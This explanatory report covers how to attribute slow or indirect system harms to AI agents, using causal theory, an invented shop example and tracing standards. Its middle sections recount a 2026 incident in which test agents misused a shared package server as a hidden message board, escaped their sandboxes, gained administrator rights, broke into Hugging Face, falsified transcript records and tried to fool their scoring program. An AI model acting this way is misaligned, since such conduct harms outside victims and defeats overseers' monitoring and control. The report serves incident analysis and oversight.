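# Attributing slow or indirect harms in connected systems to an AI agent

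## What does it mean to say that an agent caused a degradation?

Causal attribution means establishing which events brought about an outcome. The people who run computer systems do this after every serious failure, and now that AI agents change code, settings and data in those systems, they also have to ask whether an agent's actions were among the causes. An agent here is an AI model that acts through tools by running commands, editing code or calling other programs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. They think agents do best in software engineering because errors there surface quickly. This report is about the exceptions, where harms surface late or in another part of the system.

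A large website consists of many programs, called services, that each handle a task such as search, stock or payments. Services call each other over a network, so one click can involve a dozen of them. Surfing Complexity's *How incidents can teach us about what's already working well* includes a passage in which GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes how a single proposed code change can touch storage, permissions, search, notifications, caches and databases. A service is downstream of whatever it depends on, directly or through other services. As they run, services record telemetry, which consists of logs of events, measurements such as response times, and traces that show a request's path from service to service.

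A service degrades when it still responds, but slowly or with errors. If the degradation is bad enough, its operators declare an incident, restore the service, and then write a report of their investigation, called a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists user-visible downtime or degradation "beyond a certain threshold" among the reasons to write one.

### A slow evening at an online shop

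In an invented example, an online shop's checkout calls the inventory service to check whether an item is in stock, then calls the payments service to charge the customer's card. Occasionally a stock check times out and the customer sees an error. An engineer asks a coding agent to stop these errors. In the inventory client, the code other services use to call inventory, the agent raises the maximum number of retries for a failed call from two to five. The tests pass, a colleague approves the change, and the errors disappear.

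Twelve days later, on a busy evening, the payments service slows. Card charges that usually take less than a second take eight, and some customers give up. Nobody has changed the payments code for weeks, but payments and inventory share a database. The database slows under the evening's traffic, stock checks begin to time out, and the client retries each one repeatedly. The retries add to the load on the database, where payments requests wait in the same queue.

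*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes type causality from actual causality. Type causality concerns general truths, such as that retries make overloads worse, while actual causality concerns particular events, such as whether these retries slowed payments on this evening. Engineers know the general truth well, and it makes the agent's change a plausible cause of the slowdown, but it doesn't establish that the change caused it.

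### The but-for test, and where it misleads

Under the usual counterfactual test, an event was a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for that event. Halpern and Pearl trace the idea to Hume in *Causes and Explanations* (2008), and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in injury lawsuits.

If the shop replays the evening's traffic with the old limit of two and the database keeps up, then the agent's change was a but-for cause. The surge in traffic was also a but-for cause, as was the decision, perhaps years earlier, to let two services share one database. The test gives no basis for choosing one of them as the cause. In Halpern's example, a forest burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. Both are causes, and neither is less of a cause because the other was also needed. Postmortems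 call such conditions contributing factors, and usually also include conditions that only made the problem worse.

Suppose instead that the finance team's nightly report, which reads every order in the same database, ran at the same hour, and that either the retries or the report alone would have slowed payments. Removing only the agent's change or only the report would not have prevented the slowdown, so by the but-for test neither was a cause, which can't be right. Philosophers use the term overdetermination for cases like this, where two causes are present at once and each is sufficient.

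Or suppose the report was due at eight o'clock, and its scheduler holds it back whenever the database is already overloaded. The retries overloaded the database at twenty to eight, so the report never started. If the agent had left the limit alone, the report would have run and slowed payments by itself. The agent's change again fails the but-for test, even though the retries did all the damage. This is preemption, in which one cause prevents another that would have had the same effect. In the textbook example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

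Preemption can easily mislead an operator into closing the case after undoing the agent's change in a test environment and seeing payments slow anyway.

Halpern and Pearl's account keeps the counterfactual and changes what the investigator holds fixed. One first writes the system down as a set of variables, with a rule for each that fixes its value from the others. For the preempted report, on a busy evening, five variables will do, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

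- *R*: the agent raised the limit.
- *S*: retries overloaded the database. This equals *R*.
- *Q*: the report was due.
- *J*: the report ran. This is 1 if *Q* = 1 and *S* = 0.
- *P*: payments slowed. This is 1 if *S* = 1 or *J* = 1.

On the actual evening, *R*, *S*, *Q* and *P* were all 1 and *J* was 0. In the plain but-for test, we set *R* to 0 and let everything else follow. The report then runs, so *P* stays at 1, and the test wrongly implies that the agent's change was not a cause. But the report did not actually run, so we can instead set *R* to 0 while holding *J* at its actual value of 0. *P* then becomes 0, meaning payments stay fast, which shows that the agent's change was a cause. The same method does not show that the report was a cause, because with *Q* at 0 the retries still overload the database, whichever facts we hold fixed.

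Halpern's 2015 version of the definition has three conditions. First, the suspected cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, changing the suspected cause must remove the outcome when some set of other facts (possibly none) is held as it actually was. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous; otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

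On the overdetermined evening, freezing facts doesn't make the retries a cause by themselves, because the report did run. Under the 2015 definition, the retries and the report together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". The earlier versions called each one a cause outright because they let the investigator set other facts to values they never had. Halpern sees an argument for either result. He also points out that a model can include how intense the fire was, which makes the match and the lightning each a full cause. This matters for slow services because slowness comes in degrees. If the retries or the report alone would have stretched card charges to four seconds, and both together stretched them to eight, then the agent's change was an ordinary but-for cause of the last four.

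These judgments all depend on a model of the system, and people can disagree about the model. Halpern and Pearl insist that a causal claim is true only relative to a model. In their example, oxygen cannot come out as a cause of the fire if the model has no variable for it or takes it as given. Likewise, a payments team that takes the shared database as given will never find that sharing it was a cause. The model also needs enough detail about what happened. If it records only who threw, it cannot be used to distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. Similarly, distinguishing the preempted evening from the overdetermined one requires a variable for whether the report actually ran, which in practice someone must have logged.

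The definition is still disputed. Halpern writes that he knows of no way to argue convincingly that any definition is the right one, and his own gives the right answer in some of his examples only after he adds a judgement about what is normal. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a constraint he draws from the ordinary meaning of "preemption" and "overdetermination". *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later refinements, including one by Beckers in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that are together sufficient. For an incident like the shop's, the choice of variables probably matters more than which of these definitions is used.

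### Cause, trigger, fault and intent

Saying that an agent caused a degradation tends to imply that its action triggered the failure, that it did something wrong, and even that it meant harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A trigger is the event that turns an existing fault into a visible failure. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a humorous template for engineers, lists root causes and trigger separately. It describes an imaginary Shakespeare search engine that leaks a resource whenever someone looks up a word Shakespeare never used. The leak does no noticeable harm until the discovery of a new sonnet multiplies traffic by 88 and brings the search down for 66 minutes. The leak is a root cause, and the surge in traffic is the trigger. At the shop, the trigger was the busy evening, when the added load exposed a latent defect from the change the agent had made twelve days earlier.

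The distinction affects where investigators look. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, new software releases account for 37% of triggers and configuration changes for 31%. Checking the most recent change first is therefore sensible, but on the shop's slow evening it would have led investigators to whatever was deployed that afternoon and away from the agent.

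Fault requires a standard that someone failed to meet. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed system for auditing groups of AI agents, borrows the four parts of negligence law: which duties were in force, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. An agent's breach and its causal contribution to a harm can each occur without the other. Suppose the shop's rules required a load test before any change to a client, and the agent skipped it. That was a breach, but if the test would have used an ordinary day's traffic, it would have found nothing, so skipping it made no difference. If there was no such rule, and no document mentioned the shared database, the agent's change still caused the slowdown, but the agent had followed its instructions.

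Amazon's dispute with the *Financial Times* shows how easily cause is confused with fault. In December 2025 a service that displays customers' cloud costs went down in one region of Amazon Web Services. The newspaper's sources said that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If the agent did delete the environment, the two accounts are compatible. The outage would not have happened without both the deletion and the loose permissions, so each was a but-for cause. It would then be false to say that AI did not cause the outage, though it may be defensible to say that AI was not at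 fault.

People sometimes say that AI caused a failure in a very loose sense. After a run of outages at US banks, airlines and Microsoft in November 2026, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed super intelligence, telling Fox News: "I believe that it's the SI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI...* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency gave Congress a more specific account. AI models had found serious security flaws, organisations hurried to patch them, and the patches overwhelmed their systems. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also traces some of the failures to patches that went wrong. On this account AI passes the but-for test, since without its findings there would have been no rush to patch. But the outages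 could have happened this way without any agent acting on the systems that failed, and an operator who learns only that "AI caused it" still doesn't know which change to undo.

Intent is also separate from causation. The five variables would have the same values whether the agent raised the limit to sabotage the shop or to please an engineer, so evidence of its purpose has to come from elsewhere.

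### Which agent, and on whose authority

Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent whose action produced an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation on whose authority that agent acted. An investigator can succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose every agent at the shop submits its changes through a single service account. The transcript of one run, which records what the agent read, reasoned and did, may show beyond doubt that this agent raised the limit, while nothing shows who asked for it.

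Reid and colleagues' framework identifies three causes of that gap: shared credentials, an agent that serves many people without recording whose task it is working on, and an identity system that never ties agents to accountable owners. They regard all three as lapses in control that existing technology can fix. Closing the gap matters because, as they observe, nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable.

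In the Amazon case, too, part of the argument was about authority. Amazon told India Today that the root cause was an engineer "using a role with broader permissions than expected", as quoted in Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*. That explains how the action was possible, but not what the agent did with the permissions.

### Three ways in which causal attribution fails

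In the shop example, only one agent was involved, and finding out that it raised the limit takes a minute, but connecting the limit with payments is difficult. This suggests that Reid and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that identifying the agent that caused an outcome is trivial if there is only one. They consider it difficult when many agents hand work to each other, and the three kinds of failure they describe in such systems apply well here too.

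One problem is a failure of traceability, where the record is incomplete or fragmented. The shop may have kept the code change and the payments telemetry but not a count of retries, which is needed to connect the two. Shared resources make such gaps likely. Du and Chen's system signs and stores every message between agents, but they state that an auditor working from the record can't see influence outside those messages, for instance through the state of a shared environment. The shop's database is that kind of channel, since inventory affected payments through it without ever sending payments anything.

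Classification fails when the record is complete but the decisive step is still hard to pick out. A busy shop might make several hundred changes in twelve days and log them all. Even within the agent's own run, the decisive step could be the edit itself, an earlier decision to rely on an outdated diagram that left out the shared database, or the choice to run only the quick tests. Reid and colleagues treat this, like traceability, as a matter of better record-keeping. That seems doubtful, because by their own description nothing is missing from the record. The investigator lacks a way to find out what would have happened if a given step had been different.

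Diffuse causation is the hardest of the three because the harm comes from many actions, each reasonable by itself, and no single one is decisive. Suppose ten agents working for ten teams each made a small change that autumn, such as adding a retry or refreshing data more often, and each change added the same small load to the database. On a busy evening, payments slow once seven of these changes are in place. Undoing up to three of the ten makes no difference, but undoing any four leaves six, and payments stay fast. Under Halpern's definition, every group of four is therefore a cause, and each single change is only part of one. Some researchers express this partial role as a degree of responsibility. Reid and colleagues say that such a harm can only be attributed to the participating agents together.

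## How was an outage at OpenAI traced to its own agents in July 2026?

Late on 4 July 2026, a server at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped responding under traffic from many agents, as the shop's database had. The engineers who restored it found signs of a break-in and revoked the agents' credentials the same day. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that agents running the same test had since broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

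OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in the agents' transcripts. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both of which study the risks of advanced AI.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. Agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal server running a product called Artifactory. A very large number of supposedly separate agents therefore shared one machine.

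### Notes left on a package server

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it couldn't reach. While looking for a way round the block, it happened to write a file to the package server. Four days later another agent was missing a file, reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. The credential that OpenAI had issued for fetching packages also let them write files, so they didn't have to break into anything. The table of events in OpenAI's report dates the first file written by an agent earlier, to 20 April, which suggests that nobody was watching for such files at the time.

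By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from these notes. Around then, more than five weeks before the outage, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI. The report doesn't record how the team interpreted this or whom it told.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections in turn to see which ones succeed. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. OpenAI writes that they also linked it to the use of the package server as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

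The responders correctly identified the evaluation and the server, and they included the messaging in their attribution, but they misjudged what the finding meant. The report gives no reasons for the advice. Perhaps the alarm seemed explained once it was traced to a test of hacking ability, since such a test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before, since the report lists these only among the findings of 5 July.

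### The outage and the repair

The traffic went on for another week. Late on 4 July the server became unavailable, and an alert followed on 5 July. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, unfamiliar repositories, newly added scripts that could run commands, and changed settings. They opened a security incident, took the server offline and preserved its storage. The outage led them to the break-in, which might have gone unnoticed for longer on a server with more spare capacity.

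OpenAI states without qualification that sustained, high-volume agent activity caused the outage. But its report includes no request counts, load measurements or comparison with an ordinary day, so an outsider can't apply even the but-for test of whether the outage would have happened without that activity. The report also doesn't distinguish the agents' messages from their attempts to reach the internet or from plain package downloads, which would call for different remedies.

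The claim is still very plausible. After the server was rebuilt, one storage area on it accumulated about 20 million files and directories by 20 July, about 1.2 million of them message-board entries. Wijk and colleagues sampled the rest and estimated that fewer than one in twenty came from ordinary use of the server. If the earlier traffic was similar, the agents' misuse could easily have overloaded the machine. This would be diffuse causation, since no single agent's share is likely to have mattered.

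OpenAI concluded that someone had compromised the server at administrator level. In response, it blocked the route agents had used to gain their rights, restricted the requests they could make, and reported the flaw to the vendor. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The repair did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. By then at least one internal team and the responders of 27 June had seen it, but what they knew did not reach the people who decided whether to restart.

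At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again. That afternoon, agents opened a new message board, now writing their messages in folder names instead of files. OpenAI had correctly found and removed one route, but another led to the same result, just as the shop's nightly report would have slowed payments if the retries hadn't. An investigator who had asked why the agents were communicating at all might have expected this. They did so largely because many of their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

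### One credential for many workloads

By design, many research workloads logged in to the package server with the same credential, which makes attribution harder. A server's log normally records which account made each request. If thousands of agents use one account, an investigator can tell from the log that some agent wrote a file, but not which agent or in which run. To find out, the investigator has to match the log entry by time and content to a second record, such as the network address of the agent's sandbox or the agent's transcript.

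A shared account can also hide communication between agents. When one account writes a file and the same account reads it a minute later, the log looks like a record of a program storing and fetching its own data. With separate accounts, the log would have shown one agent repeatedly reading what another had written. The shared account at the shop hid only who had asked for the change, while the one at OpenAI also hid the agent.

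OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, but this did not give each agent its own identity. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI that the new board used a part of the server that required no login. Requests that had carried an uninformative name could therefore now carry no name at all.

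Only the names the agents gave themselves in their messages remained, and these could be wrong. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. Wijk and colleagues counted 19 agents that had published keys by the end of that day, and 429 signed messages. The agents had faced the same attribution problem as their operators and had partly solved it, although at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

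### Two companies, one intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed because an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. Connecting them mattered because, as the security training organisation SANS points out, each early probe was too weak to count as an alarm on its own.

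Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. It described many thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and software that seemed to be built on a tool for security research. These details are decent evidence for the type of attacker but reveal little about its identity, and the company stated that it did not know which model was involved. The agents had worked from a third party's machine in a commercial cloud and passed data through public web services, so the most visible evidence pointed to that machine and those services.

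Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made a reasonable guess about who was behind the attack. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes him as believing that his company had caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". He was right that agents had carried out the intrusion but wrong about the people who had started them. Those people were running a test and did not know that an attack was going on.

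OpenAI learned of the incident from public reports. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

At noon on 19 July, another alert at OpenAI flagged unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym, and this time they began stopping the runs, about five and a half hours after the alert. They saw no connection with Hugging Face. The activity was a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says it contributed nothing to the breach at Hugging Face. However, agents of a different model had regained administrator rights with material that other agents had left on the package server days before. A full causal account of 19 July therefore has to include those earlier runs, which an investigator of that day's activity might never open.

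Responders following up the alert found that agents had been leaving files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, and on 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. The conversation produced three matches.

Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials after detecting an attacker taking them, which gives the match some weight. The revocation alone would be weak evidence, because Hugging Face had started to replace credentials as a precaution, so a revoked one need not have been stolen. Agents had also found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where anyone could have taken them. OpenAI claims only that the match made a shared incident "possible", which seems about right.

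Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. This was the best piece of evidence because it was the only one that pointed to a particular company. Someone could in principle have planted the name, but they would have needed to know what OpenAI called an internal server and have a reason to use that name. Nobody could tell from the name which agent had acted, or whether a person had told it to.

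Both companies had also found the same account at Organization 1. Its owner was not the attacker. The agents had got into it with a leaked password or key, so anyone else could have used it too. But the two teams had started from different systems, and they were unlikely to have reached the same obscure account by chance. This evidence is not entirely independent, because OpenAI had found the credentials among that account's files.

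Together, the matches made it very likely that both companies were looking at the same series of events, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. Before they talked, OpenAI had seen agents misbehaving but hadn't identified a victim, and Hugging Face had detected an intruder but didn't know who was operating it. OpenAI's report doesn't say whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised the server's name before the call.

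### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary, which explains how Hugging Face's staff reconstructed the events. A company's logs record only what reaches its own systems, but while shutting the agents out, Hugging Face also recovered some of their logs from the outside machine they had used as a base.

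Staff worked out from these logs which commands the agents had run and which answers they had submitted to the evaluation. The agents had encrypted many of their files and split them into pieces, and an AI model, GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of them. Staff then matched the actions with Hugging Face's own records. The resulting timeline covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of the actions to 11 July.

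Hugging Face had first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so Hugging Face could run it on its own computers. The company says its AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days.

The evidence is strongest for actions that appear in both the agents' logs and Hugging Face's, since two systems recorded them separately. Actions that appear only in the recovered logs rest on one source, and the total leaves out whatever Hugging Face could not recover. The AI analysis adds some uncertainty. SANS describes the events as cluttered with agents' monologues and with test code that resembled real attack tools, and a model could mistake either for part of the intrusion. The disclosure of 16 July gives no error rate for the analysis.

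The intruder also looked simpler from outside than it was. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, estimate that about 700 agents took part.

The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The transcripts suggest that more of them wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier judged that about 60 mainly wanted this and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The reviewers had no time to check the classifications closely, and say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Hugging Face's guess was reasonable, and it was right that the agents' general purpose was to cheat on the test.

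### What the outside reviewers could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the July message board. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to the board in five days.

To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only the agent that had probably written the message, and for one it found nothing. This basic form of attribution, tracing an effect back to the act that caused it, worked well even though the server kept no useful account names.

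It had worked much less well with the transcripts they received first. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they contained only about 30% of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which the reviewers needed to tell whether a supposed cause came before its effect. They estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When they tested this method on times they already knew, the typical error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

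More troubling, agents had falsified records in at least 96 of the transcripts, around 7%, so that a tool's recorded output was not what the real command would have produced. The cases the reviewers found were small, obvious experiments aimed at fooling the test's scoring program, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the reviewers received, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its report whether they do.

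The board's contents may also be unreliable, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained wide control of the surrounding systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the secrets the agents read in OpenAI's systems included credentials for its security monitoring tool. The reviewers think tampering with the board is unlikely, mainly because the agents had little reason to do it.

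The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for their analysis. It made mistakes that they noticed late, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the review and could remove confidential details, though the reviewers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The finding that agents brought the server down on 4 July relies on OpenAI's account, because the review offers hardly any support for it. The review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the reviewers saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced. Judging OpenAI's investigation was outside their remit.

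Even within the period they studied, the reviewers don't know what caused one large event. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including important coordinators of the attack. The reviewers suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its daily counts had already fallen by half between 11 and 12 July, and anyone who had only those counts might have credited its defenders with the drop.

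### Would an earlier alarm have stopped it?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning and actions as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The new message board began on the afternoon of 8 July, and data first leaked from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. To meet OpenAI's claim, the monitor would have had about a day and a half to flag the board after it began.

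That seems achievable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board. But OpenAI extended the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the report doesn't describe a test of this particular claim or give a false alarm rate. There could be many false alarms in a test of hacking, where alarming behaviour is normal.

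Somebody would also have had to respond to an alarm by stopping the agents. On 27 June, responders had a true alarm and the right explanation for it, but they let the evaluation run. After the outage, OpenAI had evidence of a full compromise but restarted within two days. Under its new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If that rule had been in force in June, it might well have prevented both the outage and the breach, even with OpenAI's existing monitoring.

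## What records link an agent's action to a distant effect?

Investigators of the OpenAI incident had to match many records by time and content because the records shared no identifier. An operator can avoid much of that work by making sure from the start that each record contains an identifier that also appears in the next one. Tracing a harm back to an agent then becomes a series of lookups.

At the shop, an investigator would start from the slow payments. Traces of the payment requests show which services handled them and which version of each service was running. The change log shows which edits each version included and when the shop released it. Each edit names the account that submitted it, and that account should identify a single run of one agent. The transcript of that run shows what the engineer asked for and what the agent considered before it raised the retry limit.

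Any of these lookups can fail, as the step from account to agent did at OpenAI, where many workloads shared one credential.

### How a trace follows a request

Suppose a customer clicks "pay" on the slow evening.

1. The website's front end receives the click and generates a random trace identifier. In the format published by W3C, the web's standards body, this has 32 hexadecimal digits, so two requests practically never get the same one.
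2. The front end opens a span, which is a record of one piece of work with a start time, an end time and a shorter identifier of its own.
3. When the front end calls checkout, it adds both identifiers to a header, a line of information that travels with the request.
4. Checkout copies the trace identifier, opens its own span and records the front end's span as the parent. It then calls inventory and payments, and sends them the same trace identifier with its own span identifier.
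5. Each service sends its finished spans to a central store. The store collects all spans with the same trace identifier and uses the parents to arrange them in a tree.

For one customer that evening, the store might hold these spans:

| Span | Work | Parent | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Front end: place order | none | 12.0 s |
| B | Checkout: process order | A | 11.9 s |
| C1 to C3 | Stock check, attempts 1 to 3, all timed out | B | 1.0 s each |
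| C4 | Stock check, attempt 4, succeeded | B | 0.8 s |
| D | Payments: charge card | B | 8.0 s |
| E | Payments: database query | D | 7.7 s |

An engineer can see from the trace that the payment spent nearly all its time waiting for the database. The fourth stock check is a clue to the agent's change, since the old limit of two retries allowed only three attempts. Under that limit, this customer would have seen an error instead of a slow payment. But the trace doesn't show why the database was slow, because the stock checks that had filled its queue came from other customers and each is recorded in a different trace.

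The web page for Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), a news article about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has real examples of these records in its source code: a 32-digit trace identifier, a 16-digit span identifier and the release number of the site's software, 1.2. An investigator needs the release number to get from a trace to the log of changes. The page's field for the W3C format is empty, so a service that could read only that format would have had no trace to continue and would have started a new one.

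### Where the chain breaks

The most important gap in the shop's trace is at the shared database, because payments and inventory never exchange a request that could carry an identifier. Some tracing tools write the trace identifier into a comment on each database query. The database's log can then show how many queries came from stock checks and how many from payments. From this, the shop could work out what share of the load came from the retries, but not how fast payments would have been without them.

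Queues cause a different problem. After a sale, checkout leaves a message for the warehouse, and a warehouse program picks it up later. The call that carried the header has ended by then, so the link survives only if checkout also wrote the trace identifier into the message. Even then, the warehouse program may handle a hundred orders in one batch. Its span can have only one parent, so a programmer has to remember to add links for the other 99.

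A cache stores a copy of an answer so that it can be reused for later requests. Suppose the agent had also set the inventory client to cache stock levels for ten minutes. A customer could then order a sold-out item at 8:09 because somebody else's request had stored the stock level at 8:00. The trace of the failed order stops at the cache, and the request that stored the outdated stock level is in another trace.

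A timer starts the nightly report, so the report's trace has no parent and nothing in it identifies who wrote the schedule. A job that doesn't run leaves no trace, so on the evening when the retries kept the report from starting, only the scheduler could have recorded that it didn't run.

Many operators keep only a sample of their traces because storing all of them is expensive. On Southern's page, for example, the site's software drew a random number, 0.96, compared it with a sampling rate of 0.005, and marked the trace to be discarded. At that rate, a fault that affects 100 requests has a 61% chance of leaving no stored traces, and it must affect about 600 requests to have a 95% chance of leaving at least one.

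Some systems wait until requests finish, then keep only the traces of slow or failed ones. The shop would then have many slow payments to study, but it would have discarded the traces of fast, successful requests. If ten agents had each added a little load, those could be the requests that filled the database. Simple counters avoid this problem because they cover every request and use few resources. For the shop's incident, one counter of retries would probably have been more useful than a complete set of traces.

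Traces also tend to stop at the border of an organisation. The shop's payments service can send its trace identifier when it calls an outside card processor. But the processor has good reason to start a new trace, since anyone could send it any value, and it stores its spans where the shop can't search them. If the processor takes six seconds, the shop sees only that the call took that long. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to trace activity across such a border only by talking to each other.

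### Standards for recording what an agent did

None of the traces described so far includes the agent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, is writing conventions for AI systems so that traces can include agents. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists four kinds of record: events for a model's inputs and outputs, metrics, model spans and agent spans. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a single call to a model, which ends in either a response or a request to use a tool. If the tool passes on the trace identifier, an investigator can follow one path from the model's request, through the tool, to a service that slowed down a second later.

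These conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Version 1.41 required the tool's name in the span's name. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026. They still had "Development" status there, and the repository had no official release by 21 August.

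Because of that status, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* instructs existing tools not to switch to newer versions by default. This protects companies whose dashboards depend on the old names, but a company can easily end up with old and new names in the same store. Version 1.37, for instance, renamed the field for the model's supplier. An investigator who searches under only one name will miss the records under the other and may wrongly conclude that an agent was inactive.

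Even a finished standard would help less with the shop's incident than with incidents where an agent calls a live service. The tool call that changed the retry limit took a second, and the harm came twelve days later, when ordinary customers' requests ran the edited code in separate traces. Only the change log connects the two, so the easiest improvement would be to require every change an agent submits to include the identifier of the agent's run and the name of the person who requested the change.

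An agent's memory can also break the chain. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that save notes, skills or rules from one task and use them in later ones. It points out that harmless information can do damage once the agent reuses it more widely. Suppose the shop's agent saved a note that five retries fix timeouts, and a later run applied it to a different client. The later run's transcript would show the agent reading the note, but the reason for the note would be in the earlier run's transcript. To find that transcript, the investigator needs a record of which run wrote the note. Chen and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well operators can repair everything derived from a bad entry.

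In 2020 the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a method called token exchange that partly solves the problem of identifying who acted. It lets a program obtain a token, a temporary digital pass that names both the program and the person it acts for. If one agent hands a task to another, the token can list both agents. A service that logged these names would record the agent and the person it acted for in the same log entry.

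IETF participants have since proposed versions for AI agents, but an IETF draft is only a proposal and lapses after six months unless someone renews it. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking for comments on the basic questions of how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents. One of the harder questions is what an agent's name should refer to. Thousands of copies of the same model can work at once under the same product name, and an investigator needs to know which run took the action.

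### Searching from the agent's side

An agent's operator can also search the agent's transcripts for harms that nobody has reported, instead of starting from a known harm. Anthropic did this in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

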